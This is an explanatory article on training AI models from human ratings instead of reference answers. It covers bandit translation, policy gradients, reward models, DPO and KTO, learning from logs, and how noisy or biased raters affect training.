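# Training AI on human ratings instead of reference answers: how it works, where it has been used, and its limits

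## What it means to train on ratings instead of reference answers

Training on human ratings means improving an AI model using people's judgements of the answers it produces. A *rating* is a quick judgement, such as a number of stars, a thumbs up, or a choice of the better of two answers. In the older method, people write correct or exemplary answers, called *references*, and the model learns to reproduce them. Researchers worked out much of the rating method on machine translation, and developers have since applied it to summaries, chat assistants, images and music.

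### One sentence and three stars

*Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) reproduces a rating box that Facebook placed under machine-translated text. The machine translates the German sentence "Heftiges Gewitter über der Hauptstadt" as "Heavy thunderstorm over the capital," and a row of five stars appears below the translation. Suppose a user taps the third star.

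Suppose also that a translator, working separately, had written "Severe thunderstorm over the capital." That reference gives the learner a target word at every position. Training raises the probability of "severe" as the first word, then of "thunderstorm" after "severe", and so on. The machine's version differs from the translator's in one word, and the reference shows which one.

The three stars give the model a single number, which doesn't show why the user chose that rating. The user may have disliked "heavy" or wanted an article in front, or may give three stars to anything that reads like a headline. The number also doesn't show whether another wording would have earned five. In the basic method that *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Translation* (Kreutzer, 2020) describes for neural models, an update reinforces every word of the rated sentence equally, so "capital", which was right,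 is reinforced as much as "heavy", which may not have been. The model can learn to treat the two words differently only over many rated sentences, if translations with "heavy" keep scoring lower than translations with "severe".

For a twenty-word sentence and a vocabulary of 50,000, Nguyen and colleagues put the number of possible outputs to search at about 10^94 (50,000 to the 20th power). The learner gets to test exactly one. Nearly all the others are gibberish, but the learner has to already know that or discover it.

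References also have a weakness, because each is only one of several good answers. "Heavy thunderstorm" is good English, but training on a translator's different wording pushes the model away from it. A rating can at least reward a good answer that no translator wrote.

A bigger attraction of ratings, and the original motive for using them, is their lower cost. Someone who reads both languages can judge a translation much faster than they can produce one, and people with less skill can often judge too. Kreutzer points out that ordinary users may be able to say whether a translation makes sense, whether a word fits, or whether the translation helped them do what they wanted. A platform that already shows translations to its users can also collect ratings from them without hiring anyone, and Nguyen and colleagues hoped this would help languages with few existing translations.

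### The vocabulary

Facebook's stars are a *cardinal rating*, a score for one answer on a scale. A *binary rating* is a cardinal rating with only two values, such as thumbs up and thumbs down. To give a *pairwise preference*, the rater reads two answers to the same input and chooses the better one. *Implicit feedback* comes from what users do or say without being asked for a rating. For example, Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2017) suggest in *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* that a user copying and pasting a translation should count in its favour, and a user correcting it should count against it.

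Stars, thumbs and most implicit signals are *bandit feedback*, meaning they give information only about the one answer the user saw. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler who pulls one arm learns what that machine paid but not what the others would have paid, and so has to split plays between the machine that has done best so far and machines that might be better. A model learning from ratings has to make the same trade-off between the answer that currently looks best and alternatives it has hardly tried.

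The *policy* is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over possible answers. For the thunderstorm sentence, it might give one wording a probability of 20%, another 5%, and billions of others a tiny probability each. Training adjusts the policy to increase the *reward*, a number that can come directly from a rating. One common scheme maps one to five stars evenly onto the range from 0 to 1, so three stars becomes 0.5. Whether 0.5 is good depends on the rewards other answers get, so trainers often subtract a *baseline*, an average of the rewards. An answer that scores below the average then becomes less probable instead of slightly more probable. The reward can also come from a *reward model*, a second model that learns from ratings to predict the score a person would give an answer that no one has read.

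It is risky for a company to let ratings change a live system as they arrive. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, warn that some feedback is hostile or unrepresentative, citing Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post abuse in 2016. It is safer to store the answers and ratings in a log and train on the log later, which is called *offline learning*. However, the logged answers come from the earlier system, so the new one has to learn from ratings of answers it might not have written.

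### Scoring translations, and scoring raters

Most of the translation research measures progress in BLEU, an automatic score from 0 to 100 that counts word sequences shared with a reference. Take the translator's "Severe thunderstorm over the capital" as the reference and score the machine's "Heavy thunderstorm over the capital" against it. Four of the five single words match, three of the four two-word sequences, two of the three three-word sequences, and one of the two four-word sequences. BLEU takes the geometric mean of those fractions, which is the fourth root of 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2, or about 0.67. The score is 67. (There is also a penalty for translations shorter than the reference, which does not apply here.)

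"Light thunderstorm over the capital" also gets 67, although it is wrong. "Severe storm above the capital" is acceptable but gets zero, because it shares no sequence of three words with the reference. Such errors partly cancel out over a whole test set, but not on single sentences, so researchers who want a sentence-level score add small amounts to the counts to avoid zeros. These errors matter here because many experiments use sentence-level BLEU as a stand-in for a human rating.

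Human ratings need to be checked for consistency. *Inter-rater agreement* is agreement between different people, and *intra-rater agreement* is one person's agreement with themselves on a repeated item. The raw percentage of matching ratings is misleading because some ratings match by chance. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information, and agree on 70. Their raw agreement is 70%, but that figure includes matches that happened by chance.

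information while the other called them statements, 20 one way round and 10 the other. Given how often each person used each label, luck alone would have produced agreement on 54. The coefficient *kappa* is the share of the possible agreement beyond luck that the raters achieved:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35

When raters' agreement is corrected for chance, a score of 0 means they agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they agree perfectly. The correction lowers the score most when one label dominates, as thumbs up may in a popular product. If both raters put 95% of items in the same category, they would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance.

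*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so it is also 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It can treat four stars against five as a smaller disagreement than one against five, and it can handle many raters and missing ratings. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions when it is between about 0.67 and 0.8. As Artstein and Poesio note, two observers can share a prejudice and agree perfectly, so neither coefficient measures whether the raters are right.

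### Why training starts with references anyway

A translation model that had never seen a reference translation would pick words more or less at random. Raters would give every output one star, and the model can't learn from ratings that are all the same. Training it on some references first makes it produce mostly plausible sentences, so that raters can distinguish better translations from worse ones.

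In practice, systems train on references first and ratings afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues trained their German-English system on about 186,000 sentence pairs before they moved to scores alone. In the shared task, a competition that Amazon and Heidelberg University ran in 2017, entrants could start from 5.5 million lines of general text, such as news and parliamentary proceedings, but then had to adapt to about 1.3 million lines of Amazon product descriptions for which they saw only scores. Ratings look most useful for this kind of adaptation, because many references exist for parliamentary debates but hardly any for the kind of text a particular user wants translated.

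### From games to chat assistants

Researchers taught machines by approval and disapproval before they applied the method to language. *Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues) put a software agent into LambdaMOO, an online text community, where it learned from 3,171 rewards and punishments that 254 users gave it over five months. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) had people train an agent to play Tetris by sending it positive and negative signals. By its third game, the agent cleared more than 50 lines on average, and it learned about ten times faster than the best agents that trained without a human.

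Their agent fitted a model of the trainer's signals and chose the moves that the model scored highest, an early use of a reward model. In a follow-up, *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) argued for judging over demonstrating because a person who can't fly a simulated helicopter can still see whether it is flying well. They also observed that an attentive trainer reacts within moments, so it is fairly clear which action the signal refers to. Translation lacks this advantage because the rating comes only after the whole translation is finished.

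A translation model also has far more actions to choose from than the systems in the studies with human feedback that Kreutzer reviewed. She counts three to five available actions in those studies, while a translation vocabulary could run to hundreds of thousands of words. She adds that none of the studies systematically examined how reliable the human feedback was.

Researchers began applying bandit learning to machine translation around 2015. Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, took a system trained on European Parliament proceedings and trained it to re-rank its own candidate translations of news commentary. The system received only a score based on BLEU, which a program, not a human, computed by comparing each translation with a hidden reference. Training on these scores raised the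 system from 25.8 BLEU to 27.1. Training on the references themselves gave 28.5, so the scores alone recovered a little under half of the gap. Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, applied the method to neural networks.

Meanwhile, in 2017, Christiano and colleagues used pairwise preferences to train a reward model for simulated robots and Atari games. Other groups applied the approach to language models in 2019 and to summarization in 2020. Kreutzer and colleagues complained at the time that these studies advertised pairwise preferences without testing their reliability. Developers later applied the approach to chat assistants. OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released in November 2022, first on answers that people had written and then with a reward model built from people's rankings of the model's answers.

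### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Simulations and small studies with recruited raters mostly found that ratings improve a model. But Kreutzer and colleagues cite a large log of real star ratings from eBay as a case where noise may have completely prevented learning. These results can all be correct because their methods test different things.

A proof can establish that, under stated assumptions, training moves in the right direction on average. In a 2016 paper, Sokolov and colleagues proved that their algorithm converges to a point where no small change would improve the expected score, though a better point may exist. The proof does not establish how many ratings this takes, and Kreutzer later judged the number impractical for real users.

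In simulation, a program can produce millions of those ratings from hidden reference answers. Researchers can also add controlled amounts of noise to see when learning breaks down. But in all the earlier work Nguyen and colleagues knew of, the learner was trained on exactly the score later used to evaluate it, a match that isn't guaranteed with real raters.

Studies with recruited raters use real human judgements. The researchers can write instructions, repeat items to catch careless raters, and discard bad data. But they usually collect only hundreds or thousands of ratings, from people who agreed to pay attention, so a good result may not carry over to shoppers who tap a star rating in passing.

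Only logs from products in service show what feedback those shoppers actually give, but they are also the hardest evidence to interpret. A product normally shows only its most likely answer, so the log contains little information about alternatives. When training on the log fails, the cause may be the ratings, the narrow range of answers, or the algorithm.

Studies of raters and their cost can help tell these explanations apart, even though many train no model. If people rating the same translations agree no better than chance, that largely explains why training on a log of their ratings failed. If they agree well, the ratings might still reward the wrong thing, and finding out requires training a model and measuring its quality with something other than the ratings.

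## Theory: how a score can train a model without a correct answer

A rating doesn't give the model an answer to copy. Neural networks learn by differentiation, but a rating can't be differentiated because it comes from a person's judgement, not a formula. The standard solution is the *policy gradient*, which differentiates only the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs.

### The policy gradient

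Fix one input. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to answer y, and r(y) for the reward that answer would get. Training tries to raise the expected reward,

J = Σ π(y) r(y),

where the sum runs over every possible answer. Adjusting the model's parameters changes the probabilities and leaves the rewards alone, so the gradient of J (the direction in which a small adjustment raises it fastest) is Σ r(y) ∇π(y). That is no use as it stands, because it needs a rating for all 10^94 translations. But the derivative of a logarithm gives ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y) / π(y), and putting π(y) ∇log π(y) in place of ∇π(y) turns the sum into

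∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y).

This is an average over answers drawn from the policy itself, so the training program can estimate it from samples. The model produces an answer, a person rates it, and the program moves the parameters by a small step size times r(y) ∇log π(y). This step trains the model to imitate its own answer, weighted by the rating. Training on a reference takes the same kind of step, but with the translator's sentence in place of the model's and a weight of 1.

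Suppose a model has three possible answers, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that users would give them two, four and five stars. On the scale from 0 to 1, the rewards are 0.25, 0.75 and 1, so the expected reward is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.475. The model computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each answer and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. If the model samples A, the gradient of log π(A) with respect to A's logit is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If it samples B or C, the gradient of that answer's log probability with respect to A's logit is −0.6, because raising A's logit makes the other answers less likely.

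| Answer sampled | Probability | Reward | Change to A's logit, no baseline | Change with a baseline of 0.475 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.25 | +0.10 | −0.09 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.75 | −0.45 | −0.165 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.60 | −0.315 |
| Average | | 0.475 | −0.135 | −0.135 |

(All the changes are before multiplying by the step size.) With or without a baseline, the updates lower A's logit on average, as they should, since A is the worst answer. Without a baseline, though, the learner samples A six times in ten and makes this two-star answer more likely each time, and only the rarer draws of B and C make it less likely. Subtracting the baseline gives A a reward of 0.25 − 0.475 = −0.225, so every draw lowers A's logit.

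The baseline doesn't bias the result. Subtracting a constant b from every reward changes the average update by b Σ π(y) ∇log π(y), which equals b Σ ∇π(y), and this is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. The baseline does reduce the variance of a single update, which for A's logit falls from about 0.085 to 0.005. Averaging over more ratings also reduces variance, in proportion to their number, so getting the same reduction without the baseline would take about eighteen times as many ratings.

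Real language models compute a logit for each possible next word instead of storing one for each sentence. The log-probability of a sentence is the sum of its words' log-probabilities, so the basic method reinforces every word equally. A *critic* allows each word to be weighted differently. It is a second network that predicts, from the input and the words so far, what reward the finished answer will get. Nguyen and colleagues used this prediction as a separate baseline at each word. Suppose the critic predicts 0.7 before the thunderstorm translation begins and 0.5 once the model has written "Heavy", and the user then gives three stars, or 0.5. The update weights "Heavy" by 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2 and the remaining words by 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. It therefore penalizes only the word at fault, provided the critic has learned from many other ratings that users dislike "heavy" in such sentences.

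The critic learns alongside the translator by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and the actual rewards. Nguyen and colleagues first tried a critic that estimated the value of every possible next word, but could not get reasonable results. Such a critic tends to overestimate the value of words the model rarely uses. It had worked in earlier research, but there it had access to reference translations and received a reward after each word.

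### Learning to predict the rating

The policy gradient needs a new rating at every step, and people supply ratings slowly. A reward model can learn from a small set of human ratings to predict ratings for new outputs. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) trained one kind of reward model on cardinal ratings and another on pairwise preferences.

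For cardinal ratings, the reward model r̂ minimises the mean squared error,

loss = (1/n) Σ (r(y) − r̂(y))²,

over the n rated answers. If several people rated the same answer, the best prediction is their average. When half of them give one star and half give five, the model learns "three stars", although no one thought the answer was middling. Kreutzer and colleagues standardised each person's scores before averaging, so that a harsh rater and a generous one counted alike.

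A pairwise preference contains no score to predict, so the reward model has to infer one. The usual assumption is the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for the probability that one item beats another:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r̂(y₁) / (exp r̂(y₁) + exp r̂(y₂)) = σ(r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂)).

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average of −log P for the choices people made. If raters preferred B to A three times out of four, the loss is lowest when r̂(B) exceeds r̂(A) by ln 3, about 1.1. The size of the gap therefore depends on how often people disagree, so a preference that everyone shares produces a very large gap even if everyone holds it weakly.

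With a reward model in hand, the policy can practise on as many answers as the computing budget allows. The danger is that it drifts towards answers unlike any that people rated, where the predictions are guesses. Kreutzer and colleagues kept their translator's samples close to its most likely output for this reason. Developers of chat models usually add a penalty, as Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *KTO*. The policy maximises

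average r̂(y) − β × KL(π, π_ref),

where π_ref is the model before this stage of training (confusingly, the literature calls it the reference model, though it has nothing to do with reference answers). The *KL divergence* is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the policy's answers, and it measures how far the policy has moved. The policy that maximises this expression gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r̂(y)/β).

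If the reward model scores the same three answers correctly, the best policy with β = 0.5 gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.32, 0.44 and 0.24. With β = 0.1, the probabilities are about 0.003, 0.20 and 0.80. Trainers should use a small β only if they trust the reward model, because a small β amplifies errors in r̂ exponentially, just as it does real differences in quality.

### Training directly on thumbs

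The formula for the best policy can also be solved for the reward. Any policy π is optimal for the reward β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), plus a term that is the same for all answers to one input. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which depends only on the difference between two answers' rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 method, can therefore put the policy's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry loss and train on pairs without a separate reward model.

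The cancellation needs two answers to the same input, and someone who taps thumbs down has rated only one. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, for this situation. It borrows from prospect theory, in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. Write g = log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) for how much more likely the answer has become since training began, and z₀ for the KL divergence, which is the average of g over the policy's own answers. The loss is

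for a thumbs up: λ_D × [1 − σ(β(g − z₀))]

for a thumbs down: λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z₀ − g))].

For the loss to fall, a liked answer has to become more likely by more than the policy's answers have in general, which is what z₀ measures. If the model responds to a thumbs up by crudely shifting its probabilities, z₀ rises too and the loss doesn't fall. z₀ therefore works much like a baseline. Computing it exactly would take fresh samples at every step, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing each input in a batch with the answer to a different input, averaging the log ratios, and replacing a negative result with zero.

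The weights λ_D and λ_U correct for an imbalance between liked and disliked answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting them so that λ_D times the number of liked answers is between 1 and 1.5 times λ_U times the number of disliked ones. If there is one thumbs up for every ten thumbs down and λ_U is 1, λ_D should be between 10 and 15. When they discarded 90% of the liked answers and adjusted the weights, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with KTO still outperformed one trained with DPO on the complete pairs.

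In their tests on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO did as well as DPO or better. On a set of school mathematics problems, one model scored 40.0% after DPO and 53.5% after KTO, and it still scored 50.0% when KTO saw only one answer from each pair. That is surprising for a weaker signal. But the thumbs in these experiments were artificial. Ethayarajh and colleagues took existing preference data and labelled every winner good and every loser bad, an assumption they call naive. The results are good evidence that the loss works, and they leave open whether thumbs from a product contain enough information to use it on. (The thumbs need not come from people at all: *Step-KTO* (2025) applies the loss to mathematics answers that a program marks right or wrong.)

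The logistic curve in KTO's loss is flat at both ends, so an answer whose g is far from z₀ in either direction hardly affects training. For example, a thumbs up has little effect if the answer's g has fallen far below z₀. This limits the harm from mistaken ratings, such as a slip of the finger, but it also makes it harder for the model to learn from correct ratings on difficult examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this can lead to underfitting.

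*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* also argues that KTO copes better than DPO with raters who contradict one another, but the theory is weaker than it looks because it compares DPO's optimal policy with the direction of a KTO update. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and β = 0.1. DPO's optimal policy will still favour B if the original model gave B more than about 58 times A's probability, because the majority preference shifts the odds towards A by a factor of only (60/40)^(1/β) = 1.5^10 ≈ 58. For KTO, the theorem shows that an update raises A's probability relative to B's, but not that the final policy favours A.

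### Learning from a log

Everything so far, apart from DPO and KTO, assumes that the policy in training wrote the answers it gets ratings or predictions for. In offline learning an earlier system wrote them, and it chose some answers far more often than the new policy would. *Inverse propensity scoring* corrects for this by reweighting. If μ(y) is the probability (the propensity) with which the old system showed answer y, the estimated value of a new policy π is

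V = (1/n) Σ r(y) × π(y) / μ(y),

summed over the n entries in the log. Let the old system be the one above, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A hundred log entries would contain about 60 As, 30 Bs and 10 Cs. Now consider a new policy with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, whose true expected reward is 0.775. The weights are 1/3 for A, 1 for B and 5 for C, so the estimate is (60 × 0.25 × 1/3 + 30 × 0.75 × 1 + 10 × 1 × 5) / 100 = 0.775. Nobody had to run the new policy. The price is that ten ratings of C supply almost two thirds of the total, and a couple of careless taps among them would move the estimate a good deal.

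If the old system always shows its most likely answer, as commercial services do, the log contains a hundred two-star ratings of A and none of B or C, and weighting can't correct for the missing ratings. Since μ(A) is now 1, the formula reduces to the average of r(y) π(y). It gives the new policy a value of 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 and gives the highest value to the policy that always answers A.

*Exploration Scavenging* (Langford, Strehl and Wortman, 2008) proved that variety across inputs doesn't help in general, even though a service translates millions of different sentences. Its counterexample has two equally common inputs and two possible answers. The old system gives answer 0 to input 0 and answer 1 to input 1, and the new policy does the opposite. The table shows the rewards in two imaginary worlds, with asterisks marking those recorded in the old system's log.

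| | World 1, answer 0 | World 1, answer 1 | World 2, answer 0 | World 2, answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 0 | 0* | 0 | 0* | 1 |
| Input 1 | 0 | 1* | 1 | 1* |

The log is the same in both worlds, with no reward for input 0 and a full reward for input 1, but the new policy is worth 0 in the first world and 1 in the second. A longer log wouldn't help, because the old system never tried both answers on the same input, even though it used each answer half the time overall.

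*Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl, Langford and Kakade, 2010) shows that the logs of some systems can be used even though the systems never chose at random. If a system always shows one advertisement on Monday and another on Tuesday, its logs over the two days are as useful as those of a system that tosses a coin, provided that similar people visit on both days. A company that has updated its model several times may therefore have more usable variety in its logs than it realises. The method estimates how often each answer appeared for each input, and sets a floor under the estimates so that no weight becomes huge. The floor makes the method pessimistic, so it will not greatly overrate a policy, but it will miss an excellent one whose choices the old systems seldom made. The paper's main theorem is this positive result, although Kreutzer and colleagues cite the paper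 as a second impossibility result in their 2020 overview. The negative result appears only in the conclusion: no estimator works in general if the old system both reacts to the input and adapts to what it has already seen.

On a month of logs from an advertising company, the method learned a policy with an estimated click rate of 1.9%, compared with 1.5% for choosing at random among advertisements that had appeared on the page before. The obvious alternative is to fit a model that predicts clicks and show whichever advertisement it scores highest. On a smaller test set, this policy had an estimated click rate of zero. It picked implausible advertisements about which the log contained no evidence. A reward model trained on a log of translations could go wrong in the same way.

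Translation has an advantage over advertising because its answers share parts, such as words. If "severe" appears in well-rated translations of other weather reports, a model can infer that it might suit this one. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, conjectured that varied inputs provide enough exploration in this way. Langford and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule that out, because the rewards in their example have no such pattern.

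Even so, a policy can maximise the simple objective by giving probability 1 to every logged answer with a reward above zero, as Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017) proved in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*. For example, suppose a log has two entries for different sentences, with rewards of 0.25 (two stars) and 1, and the new policy gives those translations probabilities p₁ and p₂. The objective is (0.25p₁ + p₂) / 2, which rises with p₁, so training reinforces the two-star translation.

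*Self-normalization* divides by the total weight in place of the number of entries:

A model can be trained on logged ratings by adjusting it to increase V = Σ r(y) w(y) / Σ w(y), a weighted average of the ratings r(y) given to the old system's answers. The weight w(y) is π(y) / μ(y), where π(y) is the probability that the model being trained produces answer y, and μ(y) is the probability that the old system produced it. If the old system always showed its top answer, w(y) is just π(y).

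In the example this is (0.25p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ + p₂). With both probabilities at 0.5 it equals 0.625, and raising p₁ to 1 lowers it to 0.5, so training now discourages the poor translation. But Lawrence and colleagues proved that this version reaches its maximum whenever every logged answer below the top reward has probability zero and at least one top answer has a probability above zero. A policy with p₁ = 0 and p₂ = 0.001 therefore gets a perfect score. Nothing controls where the remaining probability goes, and some of it may go to translations worse than the logged ones. Stopping training early helps if the trainer has a separate set of examples to show when the translations start getting worse.

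The *doubly robust* estimator fills the gap with a reward model:

V = (1/n) Σ [ (r(y) − r̂(y)) × π(y) / μ(y) + Σ π(y′) r̂(y′) ],

where the inner sum runs over all possible answers y′ to the logged input, or in practice a sample of them. The second part is what the reward model predicts the new policy will earn. The first part uses the logged ratings to correct the prediction. Go back to the log of 60 As, 30 Bs and 10 Cs, and suppose the reward model has A and B right but predicts 0.8 for C, which really earns 1. It predicts 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.675 for the new policy. The ten logged Cs each beat their prediction by 0.2 and have a weight of 5, which adds 10 × 0.2 × 5 / 100 = 0.1 and restores the true value of 0.775. The name refers to the fact that the estimate is right on average if either the propensities or the reward model is right.

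When the log contains only A, the estimator loses one of its two safeguards because there are no ratings of C to correct the prediction. The estimate stays at 0.675, and its accuracy depends on how well the reward model generalises from other inputs. Training with the estimator still moves probability towards answers that have high estimated ratings, including unlogged ones.

In a simulation, Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler adapted a German-English system to TED talks using a log of its own top translations, with sentence-level BLEU in place of human ratings. The system started at 22.8 BLEU. Self-normalization alone added 0.7 points, and the best version of the doubly robust method added 2.0, compared with 2.8 from training on references. With sampled translations instead of top ones, the gain was almost the same, at 2.1. The doubly robust method worked this well even though its reward model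 was off by 15 BLEU points on a typical sentence. However, the simulated ratings had no human error. A log of top translations can therefore be good enough to learn from, which weakens one possible explanation for the poor results with eBay's star ratings.

### Scores or comparisons

People collecting ratings can ask for either scores or comparisons. Scores can seem like the better choice because anyone who has scores for two answers can tell which is higher, but nobody can recover the scores from a comparison. This argument appears to have support from the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory which states that processing data never adds information.

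Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested the argument on people in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* They ran seven tasks with 100 online workers each, asking for numbers half of the time and otherwise asking which of two items had the larger number. When they converted the numbers into comparisons, these contained more errors than the direct comparisons in all seven tasks. The error rates were 46% for converted and 17% for direct comparisons of distances between cities, 18% and 6% for areas of circles, and 31% and 29% for ratings of advertising taglines. Comparing was also faster, perhaps partly because each answer covered two items. The theorem is sound but doesn't apply, because people who compare two items don't first score each one in their heads. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) attributes the mistake to assuming that scores and comparisons have the same kind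 of noise.

A comparison still yields only one bit, so the question is whether lower noise makes up for that. Shah and colleagues modelled a score as an item's true quality plus random noise with variance s², and a comparison as the sign of the difference in quality plus noise with variance c². With n judgements spread evenly over d items, the best method has a worst-case squared error per item of

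ds²/n for scores, and at most (5/κ²) × dc²/n for comparisons.

Both errors shrink at the same rate as judgements accumulate, so collecting more judgements doesn't by itself make one format more accurate than the other. The quantity κ depends on how far apart the items are relative to the noise, and it is never above 1/4. The bound for comparisons is therefore at least 80dc²/n, so it guarantees that comparisons are more accurate only if scores are about nine times as noisy (in standard deviations). The real threshold is probably much lower, since the matching lower bound is smaller by a factor of hundreds of thousands. The theorem therefore shows that a threshold exists but gives little idea where it is. Shah and colleagues advise trying both formats on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise. For translation, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler found that raters agreed about equally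 well in the two formats.

When the items are far apart, κ approaches zero and the bound for comparisons becomes useless. If everyone prefers the first answer, the data show that it is better but contain hardly any evidence of how much better.

However many comparisons people make, they determine the qualities only up to a shift, because adding the same amount to every quality changes no comparison. Shah and colleagues also have to assume that the comparisons connect all the items, directly or through a chain. Preference data for chat models usually fail this condition, because raters compare two answers to the same prompt and never answers to different prompts. Each prompt then has its own unknown shift. These shifts don't affect the choice among answers to a given prompt, and Ethayarajh and colleagues note that the optimal policy stays the same. But the data can't show whether every answer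 to a prompt was bad. A company that wants to know when its model should decline to answer, or which topics need work, would need scores or some other absolute judgement.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose 60% of users would give answer A four stars and answer B three, while the other 40% would give A one star and B five. A wins 60 to 40 in comparisons, but B has the higher average, 3.8 stars against 2.8. Now suppose the minority would give A three stars and B four. A still wins 60 to 40, but now also has the higher average, 3.6 against 3.4. No number of anonymous pairwise comparisons can distinguish these two populations, and a reward model trained on them will score A higher in both cases. Star ratings can distinguish them, but only if one person's five stars mean roughly the same as another's. Standardising each rater's scores removes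 differences in harshness, but also some of the differences in how strongly people feel.

### What the proofs assume about raters

Random error is the least serious problem with ratings. If a rating equals the true reward plus noise that averages zero for every answer, the policy gradient is still correct on average, and only its variance increases. Suppose instead that half of all users pick a star rating at random. Their ratings average 0.5 whatever the answer, so the gaps between the average ratings of good and bad answers shrink by half, but the order stays the same. Training then needs roughly four times as many ratings to detect the difference as reliably, and somewhat more if the random ratings add to the scatter.

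Errors that depend on the answer don't average out. Subtracting a baseline corrects for raters who give every answer one star too many, but if they do this only for long answers, the policy gradient will train the model to write longer answers, and more data will only make it do so more reliably. Raters may also be judging something other than the answer. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, could not rule out that eBay's shoppers were rating the product instead of the translation.

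All of these methods also assume that one number can rank the answers. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards* that a correct but wordy response and a compact one full of typos might both get 0.8, so the learner can't tell which fault to correct. With comparisons, the assumption can fail outright. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores fits all three majority preferences, and the Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score.

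Finally, inverse propensity scoring corrects for how the system selects answers, but not for which users choose to rate them. Suppose 80% of the people who see an answer are satisfied with it. If one in a hundred satisfied users taps thumbs up and one in ten dissatisfied users taps thumbs down, a thousand users will leave 8 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down, an approval rate of 29%. Better answers will still score higher than worse ones as long as these two response rates are the same for every answer. But a rude answer, for instance, may provoke far more complaints than a subtly wrong one. Correcting for this would require knowing how likely each user was to respond, and the log doesn't record the users who gave no rating.

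## Simulations: how much noise in the ratings a learner can stand

In theory, random errors in ratings slow learning without misdirecting it. Nguyen and colleagues wanted to know how much they slow it, and whether a translation system could still improve with one rating per sentence from ordinary people. To find out before anyone paid for a full user study, they simulated the raters. A program scored each translation against a hidden reference using sentence-level BLEU, distorted the score to resemble a human rating, and passed only the distorted score to the learner.

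### Coarse, erratic and harsh raters

The program makes ratings coarse by rounding a score between 0 and 1 to one of a few evenly spaced levels. With six levels, 0.34 becomes 0.4. With two, every score becomes 0 or 1, like a thumbs down or a thumbs up.

The simulation makes ratings erratic by drawing each one from a bell curve centred on the true score. The width of the curve comes from real ratings of 7,200 machine translations, each judged by several workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers nearly agreed about terrible and excellent translations, but for middling ones the standard deviation was over 30 points out of 100, so a translation that averaged 50 could easily get 20 from one person and 80 from another.

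To make a rater harsh or generous, the program raises the score to a power. A very harsh rater (a power of 4) turns 0.3 into 0.008, and a very generous one (a power of 0.25) turns it into 0.74.

The learner, a policy gradient method with a critic, started from a system already trained on reference translations of TED talks. It translated about 165,000 sentences from each language once each and received one score per translation. With undistorted scores, its translations from German gained 2.82 BLEU on those sentences (starting at 38.26), and its translations from Chinese gained 1.08 (starting at 32.79). The table shows how these gains changed when Nguyen and colleagues distorted the scores in one way at a time.

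| Distortion | Effect on the gain |
|---|---|
| Six or more levels | None |
| Two levels | Smaller, but still at least one BLEU point |
| A fifth of the human variance | None |
| The full human variance | About 30% smaller |
| Moderately harsh raters | At most 10% smaller |
| Very harsh raters | Up to 35% smaller |
| Generous raters | None for Chinese, up to 7% smaller for German |

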